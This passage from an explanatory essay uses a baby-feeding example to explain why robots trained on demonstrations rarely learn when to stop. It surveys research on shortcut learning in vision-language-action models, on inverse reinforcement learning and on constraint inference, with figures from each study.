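Even 0.14 bits is a weak incentive. The thermometer matters at about one of a recording's 300 moments, so the gain averages less than 0.0005 bits per moment. A slightly better prediction of how the arm moves could easily reduce the training error by more.

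Engineers can strengthen the incentive by showing the network its ten stopping cases more often. If half the training examples are stopping cases, the possible gain rises to a full bit. This only works if there are stopping cases to repeat, and relying on ten is risky because the network might learn to recognise those mornings by the light on the worktop, which would be collinearity again. Filming another 500 feeds by the same carer wouldn't strengthen the incentive, because the share of stopping cases would stay the same.

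### A gripper that closes on nothing

A similar choice arises whenever a robot picks something up. In successful demonstrations, the gripper always lifts after closing because it has always caught the object. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on 500 demonstrations in which an operator used a two-armed robot to put a named object into a named container. They then ran 50 trials in which a script made the gripper close on nothing, and the robot still lifted in 82% of them.

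Their remedy, PerturBot, changes the training data in three ways:

- Image-editing software adds distracting objects to the wrist camera's pictures, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded movement is still correct.
- A vision-language model writes fuller captions, which specify the hand, the object's colour and position, and where to grip it.
- Operators record 200 sessions of random arm movement and 200 of failed attempts, including deliberate empty grasps. The researchers cut these into short pieces and label each with what it actually contains, such as moving the empty gripper to the left and opening it.

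The task success figures come from 50 scenes, each restored exactly for every policy. The figures for the two kinds of failure come from separate sets of 50 trials. Most of the figures are uncertain by 10 to 15 percentage points either way.

| Training | Task success | Lifted after an empty grasp | Went for a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42% | 82% | 68% |
| Twice the demonstrations | 48% | 80% | 66% |
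| Altered views only | 52% | 80% | 36% |
| Fuller captions only | 54% | 78% | 62% |
| Relabelled movements only | 56% | 44% | 64% |
| All three changes | 84% | 24% | 20% |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 88% | 12% |

More demonstrations improved the ordinary model's success at the task but did little to stop it from lifting an empty gripper. Between 125 and 1,000 demonstrations, its success rate rose from 30% to 48%, while its rate of empty lifts fell only from 86% to 80%. With all three changes, the same increase in demonstrations raised the success rate from 48% to 96% and reduced the rate of empty lifts from 46% to 18%.

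The matched controls suggest that the content of the extra data mattered more than the amount. When Liu and colleagues replaced the random and failed movements with successful demonstrations of equal length, the robot still lifted nothing 80% of the time. That rate fell to 60% with random movements alone and 52% with failed attempts alone. Fuller captions also worked better than paraphrases of the original instruction, with which task success was only 44%. Placing distractors anywhere in the picture, including in the way of the grasp, reduced success to 40% because the recorded movement no longer matched the picture.

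The robot still lifted 92% of the objects it had secured, compared with 94% before, so a general reluctance to lift doesn't explain its improvement on the empty grasps. The difference between its lifting rates for secured and empty grasps grew from 12 percentage points to 68, which brought it much closer to the behavioural definition of grasping a function. GroundFscore, which the researchers compute without running the robot, also improved.

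The failed attempts helped because operators had closed the gripper on nothing and then done something other than lift. Liu and colleagues stress that relabelling cannot create a recovery that nobody recorded, such as reopening the gripper and trying again. Their test counts lifts, so a robot that froze after an empty grasp would pass it. In the bottle example, random arm movement would not be enough if the thermometer read 37 °C in every recording. The engineers need recordings with high readings, and if they want the robot to cool the milk rather than just withhold it, they have to film somebody cooling it.

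### Recordings with the waiting cut out

Some training pipelines would remove an example of stopping even if the carer provided one. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, point out that demonstrations begin with an instruction and end when the task is complete, and that some pipelines delete steps where the robot doesn't move. Such a pipeline would delete the second the carer spends holding still to feel the drops, and most of the minute the bottle spends standing in cold water. The remaining steps would look like a slightly longer way to give the same feed.

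Jang and colleagues tested six trained models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, starting each from the same 200 arrangements of objects. When the instruction was blank, every model started moving in every trial, and five of them completed a task in 30.5% to 94% of trials. Two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model also completed a task in 61% to 73% of trials when the instruction described an impossible action. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six.

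The researchers also trained one model to hold still. In 15% of its training examples, they replaced the instruction with a blank, a neutral sentence or random letters, and made staying still the correct action. Afterwards, the model never completed a task when given these kinds of input. However, only one of three training runs reliably kept the arm in place, and the model still started moving when it received a request it couldn't carry out, a related kind of input that its stopping examples didn't include. A robot that learns from recordings to withhold hot milk may therefore still feed a baby who is coughing.

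### Robots that ignore their instructions

Robots often disregard instructions for the same reason. Suppose a baby's bottle appears in the recordings only when the instruction is "feed the baby". A policy can then infer the instruction from the picture and ignore the words without making more mistakes in training. If a parent later says "put the bottle in the fridge", the robot may feed the baby instead.

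Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, put a limit on what the words can contribute. Let $V$ be the picture, $L$ the instruction and $A$ the action. The instruction can't tell the policy more about the action than the picture leaves uncertain about the instruction, so

$$I(A;L \mid V) \le H(L \mid V) \le \varepsilon .$$

In robot datasets $\varepsilon$ is usually small, because one instruction covers a whole recording with hundreds of frames and few scenes occur with more than one instruction. If $\mathcal{L}_{VL}$ is the lowest achievable error with the instruction and $\mathcal{L}_{V}$ the lowest without it, then

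$$\mathcal{L}_{VL} \le \mathcal{L}_{V} \le \mathcal{L}_{VL} + \varepsilon .$$

A policy that never reads its instructions is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ worse in training. It is also simpler, and Xu and colleagues argue that training drifts towards it for that reason.

Their remedy is to train the movement-producing part of the model on pictures alone and introduce language only afterwards, so any further reduction in error has to come from the words. On a real robot handling unfamiliar objects and containers in unfamiliar surroundings, this method succeeded in 28 of 40 trials, against 16 for π0.5. It doesn't change $\varepsilon$, because the recordings are the same. It makes better use of a small amount of variation, but it wouldn't help if there were none.

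A dataset can also contain variation that is badly arranged. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection from many laboratories, contains over a million recordings. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that its parts have little internal variety and barely overlap. Three models trained on the collection picked up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel, because the simulated scene resembled the part of the data that contained the can.

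For two datasets with nothing in common, they prove that the link between a relevant factor $u$ and an irrelevant one $v$, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of both factors within both datasets. Suppose one family has a white kitchen and a reliable warmer, so their carer always feeds. Another has a blue kitchen and a warmer that overheats, so their carer always cools the bottle first. Together the recordings contain plenty of stopping cases, but $C = 0$ and the link is 1, so a robot could decide by the colour of the kitchen.

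The solution is to record something that connects the datasets. Xing and colleagues trained a robot arm on one object filmed from one camera position and another object filmed from a second. When they swapped the pairings, the arm succeeded 20% of the time. After they added a third object, filmed from both positions, it succeeded 75% of the time and its behavior no longer depended on the camera position. In the kitchen example, the engineers would need to film hot and cool bottles in both homes. Adding variety without connecting the datasets can make things worse. In one simulation, the researchers increased the viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations fell to zero.

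When two rules fit the recordings equally well, the design of the model influences which one it learns. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two tasks, each with its own camera view. A small model called SmolVLA learned no shortcuts, but variants built on other vision-language models did, including one whose vision-language model scored best on general benchmarks.

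Variation does not guarantee that a model learns the right rule either. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested SmolVLA on picking one of five objects from a simulated table. It succeeded 90% of the time when each object stayed within a few centimetres of its usual place, but only 2% of the time when the objects could be anywhere, even after 100,000 demonstrations. Grasping was part of the problem, since the robot grasped any object at all in only 12% of the harder trials. Most failures were smooth, confident-looking movements towards seemingly arbitrary spots, so an onlooker would have had little warning that the robot had not located the object.

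### Instructions that override sight

Making a robot more responsive to instructions can produce the opposite failure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved the requested object and recorded where six models first closed the gripper. Five closed it almost exclusively where the object had been during training, although another object was now there. π0.5 also did this most of the time, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. A second test kept the scene the same but changed the request, and it revealed two causes. Three models went where the scene's original task had taken them. The other three, including π0.5, usually went where the newly requested object had been during training, so the request had triggered a remembered location.

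π0.5 had not lost track of the object. Inside the network, its name was still linked to the right part of the picture. Zhang, Li and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction influences the movement. Blocking the route through the picture cut the number of correct reaches from 29 to 0 (by a stricter count than the one above). Blocking the direct route from the words to the movement raised it from 29 to 64. In familiar scenes, the robot with the direct route blocked still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. The two routes had agreed throughout training, so nothing had taught the model which to trust when they disagreed.

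They raised π0.5's task success in one set of moved-object tests from 16.6% to 40.8%, without retraining it, by strengthening the first route and suppressing the second while the robot ran. They also tested the *APT* method, which reached the right object more often than π0.5 when the request changed (50.1% against 44.6%) but less often when the object moved (54.9% against 62.6%). Xu and colleagues had noticed a similar trade-off in LangForce, a rival method that ties actions more tightly to words.

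A care robot told to "feed the baby" could fail in the same way. Its network might register the thermometer's reading of 60 °C, and the reading might even have some influence, but the robot would still respond to the instruction by moving its arm to the baby's mouth, as happened in every recording. A fix that only made the robot more obedient would then increase the danger.

### Who is missing from the recordings

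Carers often stop because the person receiving care winces, turns away, falls asleep or says no. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embodiment Meets Environment* that the people who most need a robot's help are the least represented in robot datasets, and that most existing data come from places with nobody else present. Collecting more data is slow even without people. About 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, a well-known model, took 17 months to collect. Recording feeding and dressing is also risky because both involve constant contact with a person.

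Datasets that do concern care mostly use stand-ins for patients, such as OpenRoboCare's manikins. In *HHI-Assist* (Saadatnejad et al., 2025), pairs of volunteers acted out helping someone up from a chair or a bed 889 times. The volunteers needed no experience of giving or receiving care, and the researchers don't guarantee that the movements are safe for clinical use. A healthy volunteer who has agreed to stand up will nearly always do so, so the helper's decision to carry on varies hardly more than it does with a manikin. The recordings therefore give a robot little training in watching the person's face for signs that it should stop.

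Privacy is a further obstacle. *CRAB-H* notes that the therapists in OpenRoboCare's recordings remain identifiable, and that replacing their names with codes doesn't exempt the recordings from data-protection rules. A nursing-home resident has more to lose from a video of being washed than the therapist does. Leaving residents out protects them during data collection, but it also means that a robot will first encounter their refusals when it is already handling them.

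### Where stopping cases could come from

The least troubling source of stopping cases is ordinary life, where carers sometimes overheat milk and residents push a spoon away. Engineers can keep these recordings without putting anyone in extra danger. They may have to change their habits, since many datasets keep only successes. The simulated experts that produced Emukpere and colleagues' demonstrations failed in 2% to 15% of attempts, and those attempts never entered the data. Returning to the same carers would also help. Moorman and colleagues plan to record six tasks in each of up to eleven settings over several visits, and on a later visit they could ask for whatever was missing from the earlier ones.

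Rare conditions may never turn up this way, so engineers have to stage them. Hot milk is easy to stage because a doll can take the baby's place. But if the carer cools the bottle in every recording with a doll and feeds in every recording with a baby, the robot can learn to cool milk only for dolls and to feed babies whatever the milk's temperature. So the carer should feed the doll cool milk about as often as she withholds hot milk from it, and the engineers should keep any recordings of real babies in which she had to wait for the milk to cool.

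Pain, choking and refusal are harder to stage because they happen in the person receiving care. *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* (2025) avoided the risk of putting an unproven robot in front of patients by recruiting 33 participants, nearly all of them physiotherapists or occupational therapists, to play patients with arm injuries. The participants had worked with such patients for an average of 9.9 years and could imitate how they tire and how their abilities change from day to day. Medical schools also use actors as patients to teach students. The method depends on what the actors have noticed, though, and a therapist may not know what a patient does just before asking for help.

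Causing someone real distress for a recording is wrong when they can't consent to it. A baby can't, and somebody with advanced dementia may be unable to. They would bear the risk, while the benefit would go mainly to a company and its later customers. An adult who understands the purpose can reasonably agree to turn away from a spoon on cue, and can probably do it more realistically than an actor. Filming a refusal that would happen anyway raises questions of privacy and permission, but it doesn't cause the distress. Since these options exist, the need for data is a poor reason to stage danger around people who depend on others.

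Simulators allow robots to be tested without anyone getting hurt. *RCareWorld* (2022) provides simulated care recipients with particular impairments, such as a man paralysed on one side, but its tasks mostly reward completion. Feeding succeeds if the robot brings the spoon close to his mouth without dropping the food, so the robot gets no credit for noticing that he doesn't want it. *HazardArena* (2026) builds pairs of scenes that need the same movement but differ in one dangerous detail, such as whether the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. These pairs make it easy to vary the decision while keeping everything else the same. However, a simulator contains only the dangers that somebody thought to program, and a simulated wince may not look much like a real one.

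Engineers can also turn existing simulated recordings into examples of stopping. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took demonstrations of a forbidden task and replaced every action with an instruction to keep still and maintain the grip. They did this because a model that stops at the start of a task won't necessarily stop partway through. Some models that had learned not to turn on a stove turned it on in nearly every trial if they took over just after the movement had begun. Others left a task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

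After training on the relabelled recordings, the robot completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of takeovers, down from 99.7%, and the researchers recorded no drops. It still succeeded at 93% to 97% of the permitted tasks in the two sets they examined most closely. When they left the permitted tasks out of the training, it succeeded at none of them and always waited, so the training has to include ordinary cases as well as ones where the robot should stop.

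This method teaches the robot never to do a certain task, but the carer's rule is to feed the baby unless the milk is too hot. Teaching that rule would require the same instruction to lead to feeding at one temperature and holding back at another. Keeping still also isn't always safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues use the method only where a scripted hold passes a safety check, and any sensible check would rule out keeping still with a teat in a choking baby's mouth.

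Engineers could write the limit for a condition as simple as temperature into the software themselves. Wu and colleagues do this for distance by requiring their robot to stay at least 10 cm from a person while cutting with a knife, even if its learned skills would bring it closer. A similar rule could block feeding above 40 °C. Such rules need a quantity that the robot can measure and a threshold that somebody knows in advance, and neither exists for a resident who is too tired to swallow safely.

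The remaining source is the corrections a supervisor makes by taking over when the robot is about to make a mistake. These can include the recoveries that relabelling can't supply. But the supervisor has to know that the milk is hot, which is no easier to see from across the room than on camera. If one bottle in 167 is too hot, collecting ten corrections would take about 1,700 feeds, and each correction would begin with a robot bringing hot milk towards a baby. A supervisor who catches 95% of these mistakes would miss about one hot bottle for every 19 caught.

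## Inferring goals and constraints from behaviour

Examples of a carer stopping are scarce, so a robot should learn as much as it can from each one. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict a recorded wait like any other movement. A robot that worked out why the carer waited could apply the same reason to bottles, kitchens and movements that were not in the recordings. Many researchers have therefore proposed that robots should infer what people are trying to achieve and pursue that, instead of copying their movements.

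Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that scores what happens, and searches for the policy that collects the most of it. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method for inferring goals, starts with behaviour and searches for the reward. A robot that inferred that the goal was a safe feed could replace the wrist test with a thermometer.

### From behaviour to reward

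Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The world consists of states $s$ and actions $a$, and $P_{sa}(s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward the carer can expect from $s$ onwards if she follows her policy $\pi$, with later rewards counting for a little less. Her policy is optimal if no other action would give her better prospects in any state. When the reward depends only on the state, this means

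$$\sum_{s'} P_{s\pi(s)}(s')\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\,V^\pi(s') \qquad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

a condition that Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives in a few lines. Any reward that satisfies all these inequalities is a possible explanation of what she did.

However, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, because both sides are then zero. If the carer wanted nothing, every action would suit her equally well, including the ones she took. Martin adds, in a lecture also called *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that any constant reward has the same problem, and that multiplying a reward by five leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the rewards "baby fed" and "baby fed with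 safe milk" still tie if all the carer's milk was cool.

### The maximum-entropy version

People don't always take the best action, and a single lapse can leave no sensible reward that satisfies every inequality. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used probabilities instead. They describe each possible path $\zeta$ through a task by a list of features $f_\zeta$, which count the things that might matter, such as minutes of crying or mouthfuls of hot milk. A list of weights $\theta$ sets how much each feature is worth. The probability that a person takes a given path is then

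$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ adds up the numerators for all possible paths, so that the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Of all the distributions that match the recorded feature counts on average, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences that the recordings don't require.

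To find the weights, a program compares the average count of each feature in the recordings with the count its current weights would produce. It raises a feature's weight if the recorded count is higher and lowers it if the recorded count is lower. Once the counts match, the program collects as much reward as the person did, even if its weights differ from hers, provided that her reward depends only on the listed features.

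Ziebart and colleagues inferred the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. Their model learned weights for 22 features, such as road type and the number of turns. The routes it predicted shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took on other trips, compared with 72.4% when assuming that drivers take the fastest route.

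In the bottle example, one feature could count feeds and another could count feeds with hot milk. If the milk was cool in every recording, the second count is zero for every path the carer could have taken. Its weight then multiplies zero in the numerator and throughout $Z(\theta)$, so any value gives the same probabilities. If the carer instead waits in one recording while the milk is hot, when they could have fed, the recorded count of hot feeds is lower than the expected count, and the program lowers the weight.

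### What one wait reveals

A calculation shows how much a learner can infer from seeing the carer wait once. Suppose the learner considers only two possible goals for her, "baby fed" and "baby fed with safe milk". Under both goals, feeding cool milk is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. Feeding hot milk is worth 1 under the first goal and −1 under the second. The learner also assumes that the carer chooses an action of value $Q$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $\beta$ sets how consistently she picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ she would choose at random, and at very high values she would almost always take the better action. In this example, $\beta = 3$.

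| What the carer does | Probability if the goal is "baby fed" | Probability if the goal is "baby fed with safe milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds cool milk | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Waits when the milk is hot | 4.7% | 95.3% |

Feeding cool milk is equally likely under both goals, so 500 such recordings favour neither. A single wait on hot milk favours the second goal by

$$\frac{1/(1+e^{-3})}{1/(1+e^{3})} = e^3 \approx 20 .$$

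If the learner first thought the two goals equally likely, it should now be about 95% sure that the carer cares about the temperature. A second wait would raise the odds to about 400 to 1.

The learner must know that the milk was hot. If it takes the milk to be cool, the wait has a probability of 4.7% under both goals and looks like a lapse. If it knows only that one bottle in 167 is too hot, the wait favours the second goal by just 1.1 to 1. If it knew that 30% of bottles come out hot, the wait would favour that goal by nearly 7 to 1, and the learner could identify the goal after several waits without seeing any temperatures. But a robot that can't sense temperature still couldn't tell which bottles to hold back.

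The robot can also infer little from one wait about how bad the carer thinks a burn would be. If feeding hot milk were worth −100 instead of −1, the probability that she waits would rise only from 95.3% to almost 100%, so the recording is weak evidence for one value over the other. The difference matters when the robot is unsure of the temperature. If its thermometer leaves a 5% chance that the milk is too hot and a burn is worth −1, feeding has an expected value of $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$, so the robot feeds. It waits if a burn is worth −100, because the expected value of feeding is then $0.95 - 5 = -4.05$.

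### When different rewards fit equally well

Some differences between rewards don't matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. One reward must turn into the other through some combination of three changes:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- potential shaping, which pays the robot for reaching a state and charges it when it leaves, so that the payments cancel out over time
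- redistributing reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average.

The third change is harmless only while the probabilities of each action's results stay the same. An outcome that never happens contributes nothing to the average, so its reward can take any value. In a home where the warmer never overheats, a learned reward could assign 100 points to scalding the baby and still rank every policy correctly. If the family buys a faulty warmer, the same reward could rank policies that scald the baby above safe ones.

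Watching the same person in different circumstances therefore helps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward. Their result covers people who choose with some randomness, as in the maximum-entropy model. In the bottle example, demonstrations from a second home with an unreliable warmer would provide the missing stopping cases. The learner must still know how people turn what they want into actions.

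### Goals and rationality are inseparable

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens without that knowledge. They divide a person into a reward $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer can learn only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any reward whatsoever, there is a planner that would produce the observed behaviour. For instance, all of these fit the carer perfectly:

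- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same movements whatever she wants.
- She values the movements themselves, gaining a point each time she does exactly what she did, and she plans well.
- She loses a point for each of those movements, and her planner always picks the worst available action.

Under the second explanation, the carer wants to shake drops onto her wrist for its own sake. A robot that accepted this explanation would again be copying the outward form, even though it had inferred a goal.

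Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding only a few symbols to a program that describes a sensible carer reverses both her wants and her planning. The new program describes a carer who wants to burn the baby and fails every time, and it predicts the same behaviour. The three explanations in the list may be even simpler than the sensible one, which has to describe real human biases. Program length depends on the programming language, so the argument holds only for reasonable languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely.

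More recordings can't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the carer would do in every situation. Engineers have to supply normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about her goals or rationality that observation can't provide.

This assumption is easy to make about hot milk, since any engineer would assume that carers don't mean to scald babies. It is harder when a sensible observer could take the same act for either a goal or a lapse. A nurse who hurries an old man through breakfast may think a brisk meal is good for him, or she may have six other patients waiting. A robot that learns from her has to assume one explanation or the other, and it will feed him differently depending on which it assumes.

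### Wrong assumptions about the carer

Skalse and Abate explain that most systems assume a person is perfectly optimal, chooses each action with a probability that depends on its value, or follows a maximum-entropy rule. All three models are much simpler than real people, and they can make different predictions. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole routes, so each gets one third. A model that assigns probabilities action by action gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. If a driver used all three routes equally often, a learner with the action-by-action model would wrongly conclude that she disliked the separate route.

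In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate examined how errors in a learner's model of behaviour affect the reward it infers. Suppose a person's true reward is $R^*$ and her behaviour follows a rule $g$, but the learner assumes a different rule $f$. The learner then infers a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. This reward explains her behaviour perfectly but may still be wrong about what she wants. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between the two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. Their analysis suggests that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the inferred reward.

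The bottle shows one way this could happen. Suppose the carer has cold, numb fingers at night and often fails to notice that the milk is hot. The learner reads the thermometer and assumes that she knows the temperature too. From how often she feeds, it infers that feeding hot milk is worth

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(\text{feed})}{P(\text{wait})} .$$

This comes to about −0.07 if she feeds 45% of the hot bottles and about +0.07 if she feeds 55%. A robot that always takes the better action would withhold every hot bottle in the first case and feed every one in the second. The carer may dread burns equally in both cases, so the error comes from treating her mistakes as choices. More recordings of her nights would only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

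Skalse and Abate note that an incorrect reward can be good enough if the aim is only to imitate. But a care robot needs the reward for situations its demonstrations don't cover, so it can't rely on one that only reproduces the demonstrated behaviour.

### Choosing between goals that still fit

Recent work accepts that several rewards will remain possible and asks what the robot should do then. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods pick one fitting reward arbitrarily and act as though it were the true one. They propose choosing the action whose loss is smallest in the worst case, over all the rewards that still fit:

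$$x^\star \in \arg\min_{x}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathcal{L}(r, x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of remaining rewards and $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

In a simulated example, a person called Alice prefers one way of driving along a road to another by 0.39 points. After six pieces of information about her tastes, the learner can narrow the difference only to between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice from the range could be wrong by 1.64. Engineers can also use the calculation to tell when they know too little. Here the worst possible error is more than twice the quantity they wanted to estimate.

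A robot can be robust in this sense without being cautious. Suppose it has seen only cool milk, still considers both goals possible, and now holds a hot bottle. It does 1 point worse than it could have if it feeds when the second goal is true, or if it waits when the first is true. Tossing a coin gives the smallest worst-case loss, so the robot would feed half the time. If the engineers set the penalty for a burn at 10 points, the best random rule still has it feed one time in 11, though a robot that couldn't choose at random would wait. The robot's safety depends on the penalty the engineers wrote down, which the recordings didn't contain.

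*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), by the same researchers, compares three ways to handle multiple rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Picking any fitting reward works only in the best case, while preparing for the worst can be too conservative and hard to compute. The researchers prefer to average over the possible rewards, and they derive a formula for the average. With equal weight on the two goals, feeding hot milk averages 0, the same as waiting. If a burn scores −10, feeding averages −4.5, and the robot waits. The weights are hard to choose. Lazzati and Metelli show that a common and seemingly neutral choice, equal weight on every reward between −1 and 1, makes some policies more likely than others before any demonstration.

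### Inferring constraints

A learner may find it easier to infer what a carer refuses to do than everything she values. Constraint inference separates the carer's reward from the limits she respects while pursuing it. Her reward might be feeding the baby as soon as possible, and her constraint never giving the baby hot milk. If she cools the bottle in cold water while the baby screams, she gives up some reward by delaying the feed. If nothing else explains the delay, the learner can infer that she is respecting a constraint.

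Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, express this with the maximum-entropy formula. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and $w$ the weights of the reward, then

$$P(\zeta \mid C, w) = \frac{e^{R_w(\zeta)}}{Z(C,w)}$$

for a path that avoids $C$, and zero for any other path. Forbidding something removes paths from the total $Z$, which makes the remaining paths more likely. A carer who wanted only to feed the baby would wait with hot milk 4.7% of the time, given the numbers above. If feeding hot milk is forbidden, waiting is all she can do, and its probability rises to 100%. The constraint therefore makes her wait about 21 times as likely. A feed with cool milk has no such effect, because feeding hot milk wasn't among her options.

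The same arithmetic can make a habit look like a prohibition. Suppose the carer could hold the baby equally well in either arm and uses the right one for ten feeds. If the left arm were forbidden, each right-armed feed would be nearly twice as likely, and all ten together about 800 times as likely. Shah and colleagues saw a similar error in a small simulated landscape, which two kinds of traveller crossed 20 times in all. One preferred grass and the other rocks, and neither could enter the water. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither traveller had visited. A robot that refuses to use its left arm is merely inconvenient, but one that refuses to turn a choking baby over because no carer in the recordings ever did so is dangerous.

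Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, identify another source of excessive caution. Some methods multiply together the estimated safety of every step. If all 300 moments of a feed look 99% safe, the whole feed scores $0.99^{300}$, about 5%. The robot can also be too incautious, taking steps of uncertain safety when the reward is large enough. Papadopoulos and Vouros therefore judge steps one at a time. They discourage the learner from valuing an unfamiliar step above the closest demonstrated ones, but let it earn credit for getting back to safety. If a bottle came out too hot, for example, the robot could cool it instead of abandoning the feed. Their learner also practises on its own, so someone has to provide a safe place for it to make mistakes.

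### A learned constraint can depend on the carer's body

Even a correctly learned constraint may not be the one the carer had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the states in which failure has already happened from the larger set in which it has become unavoidable. In its example, a driver in a forest wants to avoid the trees, so she also avoids every combination of position and speed from which she could no longer avoid hitting one.

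We can't tell from the safe recordings whether she avoids only the trees or every state from which a crash is certain, because avoiding the trees requires avoiding those states too. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the standard procedure recovers all the states from which a crash is certain, not just the trees. This can be useful because engineers want to know where failure becomes unavoidable, which is hard to calculate.

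The boundary of that set depends on how fast the demonstrator can react. Suppose the bottle is moving towards the baby at 40 cm a second when the thermometer shows that the milk is hot. A carer who needs 0.2 seconds to stop her arm can still prevent a burn if the bottle is more than 8 cm from the baby's mouth. A robot that needs half a second to stop needs more than 20 cm, so if it learned the carer's limit, it would stop too late. Engineers therefore have to infer the underlying failure, which is hot milk in the baby's mouth, and work out the robot's own margin, rather than copy a learned constraint from a person to a robot or from one robot to a slower one.

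### Synthetic violations from safe demonstrations

Many methods for learning constraints need examples of behaviour that might break them, or let the robot explore and break some itself. In October 2026, Zhang, Chou and Chiu, in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, proposed a way to avoid both. They call it Counterfactual KKT, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the best choice that a limit allows. If $r$ is the reward and the choice $x$ is permitted when $c(x) \le 0$, then in a simple case the best choice satisfies

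$$\nabla r(x) = \lambda \nabla c(x), \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, c(x) = 0 .$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the slope, which gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. At the best permitted choice, either no small change would increase the reward, or a limit blocks any change that would. Suppose the baby drank more eagerly the warmer the milk was, but the carer still stopped warming it at 38 °C every time. Warmer milk would increase the reward, so a limit at 38 °C must be stopping her. We can therefore infer the limit even from recordings in which nothing went wrong. If warmth made no difference to the reward, $\lambda$ would be zero and we couldn't infer a limit from those recordings.

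The method first trains a network on the demonstrations to predict how each action changes the state. The program then takes short stretches of a demonstration, alters the actions slightly at random, and uses the network to predict what would have happened. It keeps the altered versions that would have earned more reward than the original, including an estimate of the reward still to come. An optimal demonstrator would have chosen these versions if she could, so the program treats them as violations. Finally, a second network learns a constraint that permits the demonstrations, forbids the violations and roughly satisfies the KKT conditions at each step. In the kitchen, one altered version might skip the minute in cold water and feed the baby sooner, which would suggest that skipping it breaks a rule.

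In four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.707, where 1 is perfect. The main comparison method, ICSDICE, reached 0.425, although it also received recordings that could include violations. When a planner used the learned maps, the share of time it spent in forbidden areas fell from 17.4% to 4.2% in one maze and from 14.0% to 8.0% in another. In five tasks with more complex simulated robots, the method produced 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE. Three of these tasks involved some trade-off between safety and reward.

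These improvements are appealing for care because nobody has to endanger a baby to produce the violations. But the main experiments assume that engineers already know the reward. If they reward only a quick feed, and the carer pauses to stroke the baby's head, a feed without the pause would score higher than hers. The program would then treat leaving out the stroke as a violation. The proof also requires the demonstrator to act optimally, which Zhang, Chou and Chiu don't expect to hold exactly in practice. And the learned limit can't refer to the milk's temperature unless the recordings include it.

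### A carer who knows she is teaching

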